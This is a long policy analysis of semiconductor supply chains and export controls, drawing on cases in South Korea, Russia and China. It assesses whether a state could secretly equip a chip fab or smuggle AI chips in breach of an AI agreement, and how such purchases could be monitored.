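Photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid, comes from the fewest places. Japan makes about 90 percent of it, according to undated figures from BENS, an American business group concerned with national security. In 2019 three Japanese firms, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical, held roughly 90 percent of the market for EUV photoresist, The Japan Times reported that year. Photomasks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern, come mainly from Japan (53 percent) and the United States (40 percent), according to BENS. A fab can reuse a mask but needs a new set for every chip design. Japan also leads in wafers with 56 percent, followed by Taiwan, Germany and South Korea.

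BENS puts the number of gases at about 49. BIS (2023) surveyed chip companies about supplies inside the United States and found that they worried most about wafers, gases and liquid chemicals. The gases they most often had trouble getting were helium, nitrogen, hydrogen chloride, neon, nitrogen trifluoride and hydrogen. Even nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, can be hard to get at the purity and volume a fab needs.

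The table gives rough storage times, which vary by product.

| Supply | Who makes it | How long it keeps | Large uses outside chipmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Mostly Japanese firms, three of them for most EUV resist | Months, refrigerated | Screens and circuit boards for ordinary grades, none for EUV grades |
| Common gases | Many firms, though helium comes from few countries | Almost indefinitely, but a fab uses huge volumes | Welding, medicine, chemicals |
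| Etching and deposition gases | Usually several firms for each gas | Often a year or more in cylinders | Screens and solar panels for some |
| Ultra-pure acids | Many firms make the acid, few purify it enough | Months to about a year | Fertiliser, metals and refrigerants for ordinary grades |
| Wafers | Five large firms for most of the supply | A year or more, sealed | Solar panels, at lower purity |
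| Polishing liquids and pads | A few firms, mostly American and Japanese | Months to a year or so | Similar products polish glass and lenses |
| Spare parts | The toolmaker and its suppliers, plus dealers for old models | Mostly years | Some for pumps and valves, few for the rest |
| Engineers | The toolmaker, plus independent firms for old models | Not storable | Little outside chipmaking |

A fab that relied on hoarded photoresist would have to restock several times in the five years that Iran's raw carbon fibre could keep.

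### Japan's controls on South Korea

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced that, from 4 July, exporters would need a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea, instead of bulk licences covering many shipments. Japan's trade ministry said it had found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of such goods. Most press coverage interpreted the rule as retaliation for South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, used monthly trade data to measure the rule's effects.

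The table below combines their results with import figures from The Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan's wartime history* and Japan Today's *The high-tech materials at the heart of a Japan-S.Korea row*.

| Material | Use | Japan's share of world output | Japan's share of Korean imports, early 2019 | Imports from Japan, January–May 2019 | Japan's exports to Korea after the controls |
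|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Carries the pattern in lithography | About 90% | 92% | $103.5 million | Brief dip, quick recovery |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Etching and cleaning | About 70% | 44% | $28.4 million | Down about 97% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | Films for flexible screens | About 90% | 94% | $12.1 million | No visible change |

The shares come from Korean industry data. In customs data for 2018, Japan's share of polyimide imports was only 21 percent, probably because the customs category includes many products that the controls did not cover. Counting imports by customs code can therefore hide a dependence on one narrow grade of a product.

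South Korea bought only $144 million of the three materials from Japan in those five months, while chips made up about a fifth of its total exports. A chipmaker in trouble could have paid many times the usual price, so the difficulty was finding a product that worked.

Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to zero in August. Production at Samsung, SK Hynix and LG continued because they had three to five months of stock, according to the trade site SemiMedia. BusinessLIVE's *Samsung steps up efforts to keep supplying microchip market* (2019) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had already asked a local supplier for more in July. Samsung also ordered the acid from China and Texas, and expected testing to take two to three months, according to SemiMedia.

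South Korea's total hydrogen fluoride imports hardly changed, because American, Taiwanese and other suppliers sold more to the country. Soulbrain, a Korean company, began mass-producing very pure liquid hydrogen fluoride in January 2020, six months after the controls began. The gas took longer, and an official at Wonik, another Korean supplier, told Aju Daily that it was much harder to make than the liquid. SK Materials had a prototype of the gas by the end of 2019 and began mass production in June 2020, according to Park's *SK Group Starts Mass Production of Hydrogen Fluoride Gas*. Until then South Korea had imported all of its very pure hydrogen fluoride gas.

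Korean chipmakers had known about the risk since at least 2011, when the earthquake in Japan disrupted supplies. According to Mizuho Bank, they had not acted because Japanese suppliers did not want to manufacture in South Korea for fear of losing their technology, and because the chipmakers saw little reason to stop production lines to test substitutes for products they could easily import. Much of the quick progress after July 2019 therefore came from firms that were already close to a working substitute and now had a customer willing to test it.

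Photoresist was a harder problem. The controls covered only resist for EUV and a few other specialised types, less than 1 percent of the customs category by weight. South Korea found EUV resist in Belgium. The value of its photoresist imports from there rose roughly tenfold, mostly because the price per kilogram went up, which suggests a switch from ordinary resist to the EUV kind. EUV resist costs about $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, while Japanese resist shipped to South Korea in 2018 averaged $150. Makioka and Zhang cite press reports that Samsung's Belgian supplier was a joint venture of JSR, one of the three Japanese firms that dominate the market, so Samsung still depended on a Japanese company. In December Japan began to allow three-year bulk licences for some photoresist but kept the other two materials restricted, according to Shilov's *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists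 Exports to South Korea* (2019). Japan lifted the remaining restrictions in 2023.

The controls may have done some damage elsewhere. South Korean imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands and Germany fell by more than 97 percent in the third quarter of 2019, relative to other goods. Makioka and Zhang suggest that chipmakers paused their purchases of machines because they were unsure they could get the chemicals to use in them. But the memory market was also in a slump, and a few very expensive machines arriving a quarter later could produce the same drop. The fall in chip exports late that year is just as hard to attribute to Japan's controls.

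South Korea's experience is close to the best case for a fab cut off from a supplier. Its companies could buy openly in friendly countries, Japan never banned the sales outright, and Samsung and SK Hynix were among the most attractive customers in the world. A buyer who had to hide its identity could not have asked a JSR affiliate for EUV resist, and suppliers would have been less eager to spend months matching their product to its process. Other fabs could more easily copy the stockpiling and testing. A few months of inventory were enough to cover the search for a replacement acid, but only because engineers began testing as soon as Japan imposed the controls.

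### Parts and wafers for Russia's old fabs

Russia's position is closer to that of a state breaking an agreement. Its remaining chipmakers are small, serve mainly the military, and work mostly at around 130 nanometres, a generation that reached the market in the early 2000s. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments barred sales of chipmaking equipment, parts and many materials to Russia.

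In September 2024 the Dutch newspaper Trouw used Russian customs documents to report that Russian firms had imported spare parts for ASML lithography machines 170 times in 2022 and 2023. The parts fit the PAS 5500, a model from the 1990s and early 2000s. Reuters could not verify the findings (Sterling, 2024, *Russian firms bought spare parts for 25-year-old ASML machines, says newspaper Trouw*). Most of the sellers were Chinese middlemen, whom Trouw could not trace. Trouw also named a Serbian company, MCI Trading, as an exporter. Its director denied selling ASML equipment and suggested that somebody had used the company's name (Curaçao Chronicle, 2024, *Russia using old ASML machines to make microchips for weapons*).

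ASML said it had sent nothing to Russia in recent years. This is consistent with Trouw's account, because ASML no longer controls where its old machines go. Most PAS 5500s are still running, owners resell them when they upgrade, and ASML still makes parts for accredited owners. Not every Russian firm was under sanctions, so a trading company could place the order.

The trade in used equipment also covers whole machines. C4ADS (2025), a Washington research group, traced a plasma etcher of a model that Applied Materials advertised in the early 2000s. In December 2023 a Russian company, Engineering Group, imported a used etcher from a Hong Kong firm in a shipment that began in Taoyuan, Taiwan. The records listed a Belarusian company as the payee. About three weeks later that company delivered an Applied Materials etcher of the same weight, nearly six tonnes, to NM-Tekh, a sanctioned Russian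 chipmaker. The matching weight makes it likely that this was the same machine, but C4ADS could not establish who in Taiwan had sold it. In 2024 Engineering Group imported over $4 million of Applied Materials machines and parts, again through Hong Kong, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet.

Materials also reached Russia. The Insider's *Wafer rush* found that almost $3.5 million of photomasks for ASML systems passed through Russian customs in 2023. Epiel, a company near Moscow that prepares wafers for military chipmakers, had to replace all its suppliers after the invasion but still imported $2.2 million of wafers that year. Some came directly from Taiwan, from Pai Haung, which said that it obeyed Taiwanese law and sold Epiel only test wafers. Others came from the Chinese arm of D&X, a Japanese company. Japan bans the export of silicon wafers to Russia, and its trade ministry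 told The Insider that it had not known about the shipments.

In his 2024 report, summarised in *The Impact of Semiconductor Sanctions on Russia*, the historian Chris Miller found that the fabs were still operating and still importing Western materials. He found little evidence that they had raised output, probably because controls limited their access to tools and materials. Imports of equipment and raw materials held roughly steady overall, according to a digest of the report by the website Re: Russia. But purchases by 43 companies fell by more than 40 percent in the two months after they came under sanctions. Two months is a short time, and the steady total suggests that other firms took over much of the buying.

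The Moscow Times' *Deadly Chips* (2025) reports a similar complaint from Roselektronika, a Russian state electronics group, which wrote in a letter that chipmakers dependent on imported materials and chemicals found it hard to guarantee deliveries. One more advanced plant, Crocus Nano Electronics, had reached 65 nanometres but could do only half of the production steps itself, and sanctions put it out of business. Profit from sales at Angstrem, one of the chipmakers named in the letter, fell by 98 percent in 2025. This is poor evidence of the effect of sanctions, because the company blamed its loss that year mainly on liabilities to a failed bank, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse* (2026).

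Russia's methods work because its fabs are old. C4ADS identified the second-hand market as the weak point in the controls, which regulators seem to watch less closely because they don't regard the goods as cutting-edge. EUV machines have no comparable market because their owners have retired so few.

### Visiting engineers

Spare parts are of little use without people who can install them. A front company can buy parts much more easily than it can get help from the toolmaker's engineers, because a visiting engineer sees the room, the other equipment and the staff.

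Russia lost some of this help long before 2022. American restrictions on Angstrem in 2016 made servicing much harder, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). A related company, Angstrem-T, had bought complete production lines in the late 2000s from a Dresden factory owned by the American chipmaker AMD. It never started the planned production and went bankrupt in 2019, leaving claims of about €1.3 billion. Debt and changing owners probably did as much harm as any lack of engineers, but the purchase still shows that a full set of used tools is not enough to run a fab, as the Soviet Union had found with its smuggled machines.

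Five ASML machines, 15 to 20 years old, were reportedly still operating in Russia in 2022, although ASML says it does not service them. Local staff who have run a mature machine for years can evidently keep it going for some time with second-hand parts. They would have much more trouble with a new type of machine that only its maker has ever repaired.

A Dutch court case suggests one way Russia may replace some of the missing expertise. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer, who had worked for ASML and the chipmaker NXP, to three years in prison. Between January 2023 and August 2024 he had taken files from his employers' computer systems and sent them to a contact in Russia through Signal, Telegram and Google Drive. The files included instructions for setting up a chip production line, according to WorldECR's *Netherlands sentences engineer in landmark sanctions case*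 (2025). He said he kept the documents for his own use.

The court acquitted him of some charges, Euronews (2025) reported, and did not find it proven that anyone had paid him. It rejected the argument that the files were outdated, because old information can be very valuable to a country that is far behind, according to AFP's *Dutch court jails 'chip spy' Russian for three years* (2025). Customs officers had nothing to inspect, and the authorities learned of the leak only because the companies noticed unauthorised access to their systems. Yvo Amar, a lawyer in Amsterdam, called it the first Dutch prosecution for exporting technical help digitally, and said that such cases are extremely difficult for the authorities to find. But the files could not give the contact in Russia tacit knowledge, such as how to work out why a machine had stopped.

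### China as a supplier

China could get many of these supplies at home. Within about two months of Japan's controls, SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi had entirely replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride with Chinese, according to SemiMedia's *SK Hynix Wuxi Plant has completely used hydrogen fluoride produced in China* (2019). By 2026 South Korea had replaced much of its dependence on Japan with dependence on China, as its own hydrogen fluoride suppliers were getting around 90 percent of their raw material from there, according to Borecraft's *Samsung and SK hynix face a hydrofluoric acid cost shock from China* (2026). Sulfuric acid, which is needed to make hydrogen fluoride, became scarce after a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, and China stopped exporting it on 1 May 2026. By then Chinese hydrogen fluoride cost about 40 percent more than in January.

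China is weaker in products that need more processing. It has over three-quarters of the world's capacity for polysilicon, the raw material for wafers, but makes less than 5 percent of the wafers, by BENS's older count. In 2018, Chinese photoresist sold in South Korea for about $5 a kilogram, a thirtieth of the Japanese price, which suggests a much simpler product. Chinese firms have worked on better resists since, but Japanese firms probably still supply most of the resist for China's more advanced production lines.

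Part of the gap is due to how China has divided its subsidies. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) reports that 65 percent of an early $12.7 billion round of Chinese chip subsidies went to fabs and only 8 percent to equipment and materials together. Khan recommended that the United States and its allies refuse licences for photomasks and photoresists because these are among the few materials that China cannot make well enough for advanced chips. A cut-off would give China a much stronger reason to spend more on making them, as it did for South Korea in 2019.

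Controls on supplies already reach some Chinese fabs, as the American fine over SMIC's cleaning brushes showed. Japan controls EUV resist and could refuse licences. In August 2024 the Dutch government was reportedly planning to let some of ASML's licences for maintenance and spare parts in China lapse. But the rules leave out many parts. When the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur asked about a list of items sold to Chinese chipmakers, ASML (2025) replied that they were older, generic parts and materials that needed no licence. A commentary in Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade magazine, argues that the government has neither the staff nor the expertise to check every component of a lithography machine. That seems right, and an AI agreement that tried to license each part would have the same problem.

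### What a covert buyer could get

A state equipping a fab in secret could probably buy common gases, ordinary acids and parts for older tools easily. These goods have many sellers and many innocent buyers, and Russia has obtained parts despite an embargo that most of the main supplier countries joined. Hydrogen fluoride would attract somewhat more attention, because governments control it as an ingredient of chemical weapons. Purity is the larger obstacle. A state could buy ordinary acid and refine it itself, as Korean firms did, but it would need a running production line to test the result.

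Other supplies are better suited to hoarding. Sealed wafers, many etching and deposition gases, and most spare parts keep for a year or longer, so a state could buy them while its purchases still looked normal or were still legal. China similarly bought lithography machines before controls took effect. But the state might guess wrong about which part will fail, and a machine can stand idle because one part is missing. Buying complete spare machines, as the Soviet buyers did, solves this only for cheap tools.

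Photoresist, polishing liquids and the purest acids are hard to stockpile because they spoil within months or about a year. A state making older chips might order resist every few months through a front company that claims to make screens or circuit boards. That cover would not work for EUV resist, which has few buyers, nearly all of them running machines that ASML has installed and counted. The state would need a domestic producer, a supplier willing to break the rules, or an existing EUV customer willing to order more than it uses and pass on the rest. MKS's sales staff in Shanghai padded orders in much the same way, but they had far more customers to hide among.

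Secretly servicing the newest machines is harder still. A state could hire retired engineers, as the Shenzhen laboratory did, but they would need new parts that only ASML and its suppliers make. With older tools, it could find independent technicians and used parts on the open market, but it would have to accept older chips.

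## Could a hidden fab be equipped through such channels?

No state is known to have secretly equipped a leading-edge fab. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that nobody could do it today because such a fab is too large and complex to build in secret. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also think that secretly building a chip supply chain would be very difficult. The smuggling record mostly supports these views, but the chance of success depends heavily on the buyer, and China is in a much stronger position than anyone else.

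### What earlier buyers managed

The table compares the best-documented schemes. The last column counts from the first known purchase, deal or front company.

| Case | Items | Possible suppliers | Buying | Designs | Who protected the buyer | What exposed it | How long it ran first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, from 1975 | Thousands each of several parts | Nearly 100 firms on Khan's list | Repeated, for over 25 years | Khan copied them | Pakistan, and American interests in Afghanistan | Enquiries to suppliers, tip-offs, the press | 1 year to official suspicion, 4 to press reports |
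| Libya, 1997–2003 | About a million parts ordered | Many, but few for rotors | One order, many shipments | Khan sold them | Khan's standing in Pakistan, weak controls in Dubai | Spies in the network | 3 years to official knowledge, 6 to the seizure |
| Iran's pressure gauges, 2009–11 | 1,185 | A few | 11 shipments | Khan sold them | Iran, and the seller's own sales staff | American investigation | 3 years to the first arrest |
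| Bruchhausen for the Soviet bloc, 1974–80 | Over 300 consignments | Several for most tools | Repeated | Not needed, finished machines | The Soviet state, secrecy in neutral countries | Anonymous letters, suppliers' reports | Nearly 3 years to the first letter, over 5 to the searches |
| SMIC's implanters, 2020–22 | 54 machines | A few | Repeated | Not needed, finished machines | China, and a supplier that thought the sales legal | Unclear | 2 years to public disclosure |
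| Russia's ASML parts, 2022–23 | 170 imports | Many dealers | Repeated | Not needed, old machines | Russia, and middlemen in China | Journalists with customs records | About 2 years |
| Shenzhen prototype, to 2025 | One machine, number of parts unknown | One for the best mirrors, dealers for used parts | Unknown | Former ASML engineers | China | People who knew the project | Up to 6 years, and most of a year after completion |

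The last column is biased because only schemes that came to light can appear in it. Others may have run for decades.

The size of an order seldom gave these buyers away. Libya ordered by far the most parts, but spies exposed that deal, and informants exposed Bruchhausen and the Shenzhen machine. A hidden fab would involve many more people who could inform on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes a similar point about secret AI computing, which would probably involve many accomplices if a state spread it very widely. A fab would need many accomplices even on a single site, including thousands of construction workers.

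The buyers did best when many firms could supply the goods, or when someone at the seller wanted the business, as at MKS in Shanghai and Applied Materials. They did worst with products that only a few firms could make and none would sell to them, such as the rotors Libya needed and the mirrors the Shenzhen team needed. A leading-edge fab needs many such products, of which ASML's EUV machine is the best known.

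A hidden fab would also not be enough to make AI chips, which need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, and TSMC dominates the packaging. The House Select Committee on China wrote in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) that China was not mass-producing HBM in April 2026. A state hiding its whole supply chain would have to equip a memory plant and a packaging line too, or buy memory abroad and hide those purchases.

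### The arithmetic of getting noticed

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the number of purchases matters. Suppose each purchase independently has a 0.5 percent chance of attracting the attention of a government that would object. The chance that at least one of *n* purchases attracts such attention is 1 − 0.995^n, which is about 22 percent for 50 purchases and about 99 percent for 1,000, roughly the number of tools in a large fab. If the buyer routes everything through 20 channels, each with the same 0.5 percent chance, the total falls to about 10 percent.

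That last figure assumes that a company placing 50 orders for chip tools attracts no more attention than a company placing one, which is hard to believe. If every order added its own 0.5 percent risk, the figure would be 99 percent again. Using few channels also makes each detection more damaging. On average, five of the 1,000 purchases are detected either way. With separate purchases the buyer almost certainly loses a few, while with 20 channels it usually loses none but sometimes loses 50 at once.

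To stop a project, officials must understand the purchases they notice and act on them. Suppose they correctly understand one in five of the purchases they notice, and act on half of the ones they understand. Each purchase then has a 0.05 percent chance of causing the buyer real trouble.

| Purchases | Somebody notices at least one | Somebody notices, understands and acts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 channels | 10% | 1% |
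| 50 | 22% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |
| 1,000, then 500 a year for five years | Almost 100% | 83% |

The bottom row adds orders for gases, chemicals and parts after the fab opens. Under these assumptions, five years of restocking more than doubles the risk the builder took in buying the tools.

Real purchases are not independent, because their chances of being noticed depend on shared factors, such as how alert the sellers are or whether an intelligence agency already has a source. Suppose that nine projects in ten face relaxed sellers and a 0.1 percent chance of being noticed per purchase, while the tenth faces alert sellers and a 4.1 percent chance. The average is still 0.5 percent, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 purchases is noticed falls from 99 percent to about 67 percent. But using the same middleman for many purchases raises the risk of exposure once investigators catch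 him, because his records can reveal all his earlier deals, as Bruchhausen's files and Cheng's computer did.

Some purchases are also much easier to hide than others. An order for a vacuum pump attracts almost no attention, while ASML would notice almost any irregular order for an EUV machine. The whole project is at least as likely to be detected as its most conspicuous purchase, so a builder gains little from hiding a thousand pumps and valves if it must also buy one machine it cannot hide.

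People often notice signs of illicit procurement without understanding them. Fairchild kept selling to Maluta even though he refused installation, and Malaysia's own nuclear experts could not identify SCOPE's centrifuge parts from pictures. Chip tools are even easier to misread, because only the combination of tools would be suspicious, and no single toolmaker sees all of it.

Officials who understand may still not act. The Dutch security service chose not to investigate Khan's associate Slebos, and the United States waived its sanctions on Pakistan for the sake of the war in Afghanistan. China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). A government might take a breach of an AI agreement more seriously than an ordinary export offence, but high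 stakes do not guarantee action, since the Dutch and American decisions were made while Pakistan was pursuing nuclear weapons.

### A state without a chip industry

A state that has never made chips would have to buy nearly everything abroad, so the rows for 1,000 or more purchases come closest to its position. It would also lack a cover story, because an order for one more etcher is routine in Taiwan or Arizona but would surprise a salesperson if it came from a country with no fabs. The salesperson might believe that the country was starting a chip industry, but then the fab would no longer be hidden.

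Cost is another obstacle. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* puts the cost of a new fab at $10–20 billion, at least fifty times the $200 million that Libya thought it was paying for its enrichment plant. Few states could spend that much without leaving traces in their budgets or bank records.

Such a state would probably fail to staff its fab even if nobody noticed its purchases. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* explains that running a fab takes many engineers and technicians with tacit knowledge. Angstrem-T had a full set of used tools and was in a country with some chipmaking experience, but it never started production. Most countries also have far fewer citizens with ASML experience to recruit than China had for the Shenzhen laboratory.

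The best hope for such a state would be a supplier government that kept the secret, as China did when it sold Pakistan ring magnets. China could supply many of the tools and some of the engineers. But if China were willing to help another country break an AI agreement, it would be simpler to send finished chips or let that country use computers in China. Past sellers of whole plants, such as Khan, had customers who could not easily buy what the plants would make.

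### A sanctioned state with old fabs

Russia has working fabs, experienced staff and an ordinary reason to order parts. It could probably use secondhand tools, which its firms already import through Hong Kong, to equip a small hidden line for older types of chips. Some equipment could also come from existing fabs, without new purchases.

Such a line would be little use for advanced AI. Russia's chipmakers work mostly at about 130 nanometres, while TSMC reached 7 nanometres in 2018, according to Patel and colleagues. To close even part of that gap, Russia would need immersion lithography machines and people to maintain them. The most likely source of both is China, where fabs have upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand components and independent engineers, according to a Financial Times report cited by the House Select Committee on China. Russia would have to outbid Chinese fabs that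 badly want the same equipment.

Older fabs could matter more in the future. An AI agreement might set a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which AI training becomes dangerous enough to control. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that this threshold may fall over time, and that covert fabs would then become feasible because simpler ones would be good enough. They argue that detecting fabs would not be the first part of enforcement to fail, because a fab would still be larger and easier to find than the secret data centre that would use its chips.

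That argument fits a newly built fab better than an old one. With an old fab, Russia would only need to hide some of what it makes there, because everyone already knows about the building. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors out of their analysis, although an old fab would be more likely to make chips like those than modern AI accelerators. Still, old chips need far more electricity for the same amount of computing, so a data centre full of them would be large, hot and fairly easy to spot.

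### A state with its own chip industry

China already owns the tools a hidden fab would need, so it would not have to buy them. It has several hundred DUV lithography machines, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026). It has also spent tens of billions of dollars a year on other foreign tools. Chinese toolmakers supplied 35 percent of the equipment Chinese chipmakers bought in 2025, up from 25 percent a year earlier, according to press reports cited by the House Select Committee on China. American Affairs forecasts that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will probably be able to run with half its tools made in China. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese fabs often install a domestic tool next to a foreign one and run the same experiments on both, which helps the Chinese toolmaker catch up.

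If a hidden fab needs 1,000 tools and gets 970 from Chinese makers, warehouses or existing fabs, it has to buy only 30 abroad. If each of those purchases has a 0.5 percent chance of being noticed, the chance that at least one is noticed is about 14 percent. Foreign export records would show the imported tools among the 970 as lawful sales to a legal fab, often from years before.

Outsiders would have trouble checking whether those tools were still there. American officials who want to see a tool in China need permission from the Chinese authorities, may wait weeks or months, and must go with an escort, according to a House letter quoted by the House Select Committee on China. The toolmakers' engineers are better placed to notice a missing machine, but the American ban on servicing advanced Chinese fabs has kept some of them out, and the MATCH Act would keep out more.

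Servicing is also the main weakness of a diverted fab. CNAS (2025) estimates that China's immersion machines would degrade significantly within a year without regular foreign maintenance. Patel and colleagues thought in 2024 that existing Chinese fabs would be badly handicapped or even inoperable within six months if the United States blocked all tools and servicing with any American content. Both want tighter controls, so they have a reason to stress China's dependence. Their estimates also concern the whole industry, whereas a hidden fab might need ten immersion machines, which China could keep running for years with parts from its hundreds of others.

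China may not need a separate building to make chips secretly. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) distinguishes undeclared fabs from secret production at declared ones. A declared fab already has the staff, power supply and deliveries of chemicals, and a modest secret increase in output could look like ordinary variation. It can also be hard to determine what a fab officially makes. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, escaped American controls after the 2023 rules changed a measurement, and then renamed its 17- or 18.5-nanometre process "19 nanometres" without changing how it worked.

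This buyer is limited by what the diverted tools can make. China has no EUV machines, and the House Select Committee on China estimates that 5 to 20 percent of Huawei's AI chips work, compared with 60 to 80 percent of Nvidia's. Fedasiuk and Torres expect that in 2026 China's machines will be able to print millions of advanced processor dies, the pieces of silicon that are cut from a wafer and become chips. The House Select Committee cites an estimate that Chinese-made HBM would be enough for only 275,000 of Huawei's leading AI processors that year. Both figures could be right, because a die is useless for AI without memory. If they are, a state that diverted a few percent of its lithography machines might still struggle to use the dies. It would have to take memory from its declared production, where the loss would be easier to see, or use stocks it had imported earlier.

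A hidden Chinese fab for chips at about 7 nanometres therefore looks feasible, and foreign purchase records would probably not reveal it. It would be small and wasteful, and people would be the most likely source of a leak. China cannot build a hidden fab for the most advanced chips until it has its own EUV machines, but then ASML's count of its customers would no longer help to find one.

### Smuggling finished chips instead

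Any of these buyers might do better to smuggle AI chips than to equip a hidden fab. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an H100, an Nvidia AI chip released in 2022.) The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

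Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips have been diverted. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents reported in indictments and the press, then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling, which gives a central figure of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells, which gives about 700,000. The weakest step is the first estimate's assumption that about a quarter of all diversion has come to light, which Epoch AI based partly on the detection rate for tax evasion. It allows for anything between 10 and 80 percent. Similar earlier estimates from CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk are only weak confirmation, because Epoch AI modelled its count of dealers on CNAS's work and ChinaTalk built on the same study.

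Even the low end is large compared with what a hidden fab could make. Suppose a fab processes 1,000 wafers a month, each wafer has room for 60 large processors, and 5 to 20 percent of them work. It would produce 36,000 to 144,000 working processors a year. If each one matched an H100, which is a generous assumption for a Chinese chip, the fab would need roughly 5 to 18 years to equal Epoch AI's central estimate.

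Smugglers also operate in the much less guarded market for servers. In October 2026, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, a Californian who owned a small computer company called EarthMade, over $300 million of servers. According to the indictment, as reported in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026), Lui and others bought servers in 2023 and 2024, named false end users, and sent the goods through Malaysia and Singapore. EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months. In one alleged deal, it ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, and a member of the group later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. If these allegations are true, the scheme used the same methods as Bruchhausen's, and the arrest came about two years after the last deals.

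Checks by the supplier have not always helped. One order of 2,400 chips was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment was installed properly, and Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. According to the House Select Committee on China, they allegedly used dummy servers and false documents to deceive auditors. The committee's chairman said this would be the largest export control violation in American history (Moolenaar, 2026, *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*).

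Huawei is said to have used a different method and had TSMC, the world's best fab, make its chips. According to the House Select Committee on China, TSMC produced nearly three million chiplets, small dies that go into a larger processor, for the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, which ordered them as its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts the number at more than two million, obtained through front companies, and describes this as an allegation. Either number is more than the fab in the example above could make in ten years. Sophgo was a real company with its own customers, so TSMC had less reason to doubt it than a new firm. The scheme was discovered in October 2024, when researchers found a TSMC chiplet inside one of Huawei's processors. A state with a hidden fab could avoid being discovered this way by never letting its chips leave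 the country.

Finished chips are also easier to hide than a fab. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A large fab can draw 100 megawatts, which would run about 100,000 smuggled H100s, and the state could spread those chips over many sites.

The main drawback of smuggling is that it depends on an open market. About 20 million frontier AI chips exist, and resellers trade them in many countries. If an agreement stopped production or tracked every new chip, smugglers would have far fewer to divert, so a state planning to cheat would do best to stockpile chips beforehand. According to a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that a well-run Chinese effort starting a year before a deal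 could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its central estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

A stock like that ages, and nobody can replace it once the market closes. For a state with no chip industry, or only old fabs, it is still clearly the better choice, since the alternative is a fab that would probably never work. China could do both, but secretly diverting tools would make most sense if it expected an agreement to last many years, because a hidden fab could keep replacing chips that wore out or became outdated.

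## Watching purchases under an AI agreement

An agreement to limit AI would probably require each party to declare its fabs and AI chips. Inspectors can check that a declaration is correct by visiting the sites on it, but to check that it is complete they need other leads, such as purchases. Governments and the IAEA have also looked for signs of secret nuclear work in purchases. The 2015 nuclear deal required approval for each of Iran's sensitive imports, and since 2004 an IAEA unit has studied trade records and suspicious enquiries to suppliers.

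### The Iran deal's procurement channel

The deal allowed Iran to import controlled goods if each sale went through a "procurement channel". The selling country's government sent a proposal to the UN Security Council. A working group of the deal's parties assessed it, their Joint Commission made a recommendation, and the Council decided, according to the Procurement Working Group's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2016). Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* calls the channel the deal's only novel monitoring method.

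The channel covered the nuclear and dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, even for civilian buyers outside the nuclear industry, according to *Information on the Procurement Channel*, a guide from the EU's diplomatic service. It also covered anything else the selling state thought could help Iran break the deal. Firms working on three projects the deal called for, such as rebuilding the Arak reactor, only had to give ten days' notice and be able to check the end use, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)*.

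Governments rarely used the Iran nuclear deal's procurement channel. They submitted 16 proposals between January 2016 and mid-June 2017, two of them for equipment going to Iran only for display at an exhibition, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*. In May 2018 the United States left the working group, and much of the trade that the channel could approve became open to American sanctions. The group received no new proposals in the second half of 2019, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2019). The Joint Commission's 2020 report lists three for June to December 2020, all from one state. By late May 2025 the group had met 99 times, with no proposals under review at the last five meetings, according to the Joint Commission's 2025 report.

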